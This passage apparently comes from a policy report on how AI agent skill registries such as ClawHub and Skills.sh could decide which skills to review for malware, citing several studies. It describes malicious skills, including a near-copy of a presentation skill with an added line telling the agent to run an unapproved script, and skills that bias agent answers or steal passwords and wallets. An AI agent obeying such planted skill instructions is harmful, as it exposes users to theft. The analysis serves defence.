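|---|---|---|
| Most downloaded 1% | 652 | 163 |
| Most downloaded 10% | 6,518 | 1,630 |
| Any privileged capability | 54,700 | 13,700 |
| At least four privileged capabilities | 16,200 | 4,060 |
| New or newly visible between 22 June and 14 July | 4,522 | 1,130 |

Reviewing the most downloaded 1% of skills by hand would take one person about a month and cover 21.36% of downloads. Of the options in the table, this protects the most people for the effort if the threat is a skill that is already popular. But it would miss new malicious skills, which start with no downloads, and the least downloaded half of ClawHub, which still accounts for 11.7 million downloads.

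Popular skills are worth checking early because more people are exposed to them, but popularity doesn't seem to make a skill much more or less likely to be flagged. On Skills.sh, at least one scanner flagged 19.3% of all skills, 16.2% of those with more than 1,000 installs and 21.4% of those in repositories with more than 1,000 stars. These flags aren't confirmed attacks, so they don't measure how the rate of malicious skills varies with popularity.

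Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven simple features, including downloads and stars, consistently predicted which skills would stay listed. Downloads did not. In random pairs of one skill that stayed and one that disappeared, the skill that stayed had more downloads about 40% of the time in a selected sample from March, 60% of the time among all June listings, and 32% of the time among June listings that already existed in March.

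Skill age explains much of the reversal. Between June and July, about 3.3% of the skills created after 20 March disappeared, compared with 1.5% of older ones, and the newer skills had had less time to collect downloads. After the researchers adjusted for age, skills with more downloads were slightly less likely to stay listed. None of the seven features kept a positive association when the researchers looked only at the older skills.

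This result shows that a rule fitted to one month's data may point the wrong way three months later. It doesn't prove that popularity is useless for finding malicious skills, because a skill can also disappear when its owner deletes it. Xiong and Zhang recommend that registries recalibrate such measures regularly. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. An attacker would benefit from inflating a skill's download count if high counts led to less scrutiny, but would draw reviewers to the skill if they led to more.

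Reviewing only skills with privileged capabilities targets those that can do more damage, but it would save little work on ClawHub, where Xiong and Zhang found evidence of at least one such capability in 85.06% of readable skills. Reviewing only the 25.25% with four or more would still take two full-time reviewers about a year.

The evidence is also rough because nearly all of it came from matching patterns in the text, where a web address can count as evidence of network access. The researchers say the detector needs validation before a registry uses it to order a review queue. A skill that makes an agent give biased answers might need none of the twelve capabilities.

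Liu and colleagues warn that ranking skills by severity would systematically miss the most sophisticated attacks. In their data, 60.3% of the vulnerabilities in the most advanced malicious skills were high or critical, compared with 71.4% in the simplest. But the advanced skills averaged 7.3 vulnerabilities each, against 2.8 for the simplest, so they had about 4.4 high or critical ones compared with two. Ranking skills by the number of these vulnerabilities, instead of by average severity, would keep the advanced skills from being placed too low in the queue.

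Holzbauer and colleagues suggest prioritizing newly added and widely installed skills, and scanning only what has changed. This would catch a campaign early, when removal protects the most people, and the workload would depend on new publications rather than the size of the registry. The approach is weaker against old skills when the outside content they rely on changes.

Comparing a new skill with similar approved ones can save review time and make malicious near-copies easier to spot, provided that the registry reviews the differences. Liu and colleagues found a malicious presentation skill that was 98.3% similar to a legitimate one. The attacker had added three lines to a 484-line document. A registry that didn't count near-copies of approved skills as new, and so skipped them, would have passed it. A reviewer who saw only the differences would have had three lines to read, one of which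 told the agent to run a script that the original didn't have.

Reviewing one skill from each unfamiliar publisher first would have worked well against the actor behind 85 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. The first round would also be small, because Skills.sh has about one owner for every 16 skills collected there. However, a registry might then review established accounts too lightly, and attackers can buy or take over those accounts.

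Using a publisher's record to decide whose skills to examine first is fairer than using it to decide whose skills to trust. An honest newcomer loses little by being examined early if the review is quick. But if a registry hides skills until they earn some reputation, newcomers can't earn any because nobody can find their work. Requiring at least one star or comment would have held back about 50,700 ClawHub listings in June. Those listings weren't unusually powerful. Evidence of a privileged capability appeared in 84.3% of the readable ones, almost the same share as in the whole registry.

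A registry could also set aside some of its reviews for skills chosen at random. If it used 400 of the 4,000 reviews this way and 1% of skills were malicious, it would expect to find only about four malicious skills, so random review is a poor way to clean up a registry. But it lets the registry estimate how often the other rules miss malicious skills, and it gives skills that no rule selects some chance of a review.

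### Who pays

Outside companies supply many of the scanners that registries use, so registries may not pay the full cost of scanning. Registries can use tools they might not be able to build, but they depend on the suppliers to keep offering them on acceptable terms. The cost figures above don't show how suppliers and registries split the cost.

Researchers have done much of the most time-consuming work. If each review took 15 minutes, the two people who each checked 762 sandbox alarms for Liu and colleagues would have spent about 380 hours in total. Registries can make such work harder by withdrawing data. Xiong and Zhang lost access to ClawHub's archive of skill files and found that the registry had stopped providing the text of user comments.

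Skill authors lose time to delays, appeals, and documenting or signing their skills. A registry that blocks every flagged skill until its author appeals saves money by shifting work to authors. If it instead publishes flagged skills with a warning, it leaves the investigation to users, most of whom are less able to do it than the registry's reviewers.

Unchecked skills can also harm users, who may have a password stolen or a cryptocurrency wallet emptied. These losses don't appear in the registry's accounts, so a registry that compares only its own spending on different scanners will tend to check too little.

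Attackers can publish many malicious skills with little effort. The publisher of the 85 related skills used one template to imitate 85 brands, while a registry has to process every copy. A publication fee or a daily limit on each account would make this harder, but it would also affect honest authors who publish large collections. A limit only on new accounts would again put the burden on newcomers.
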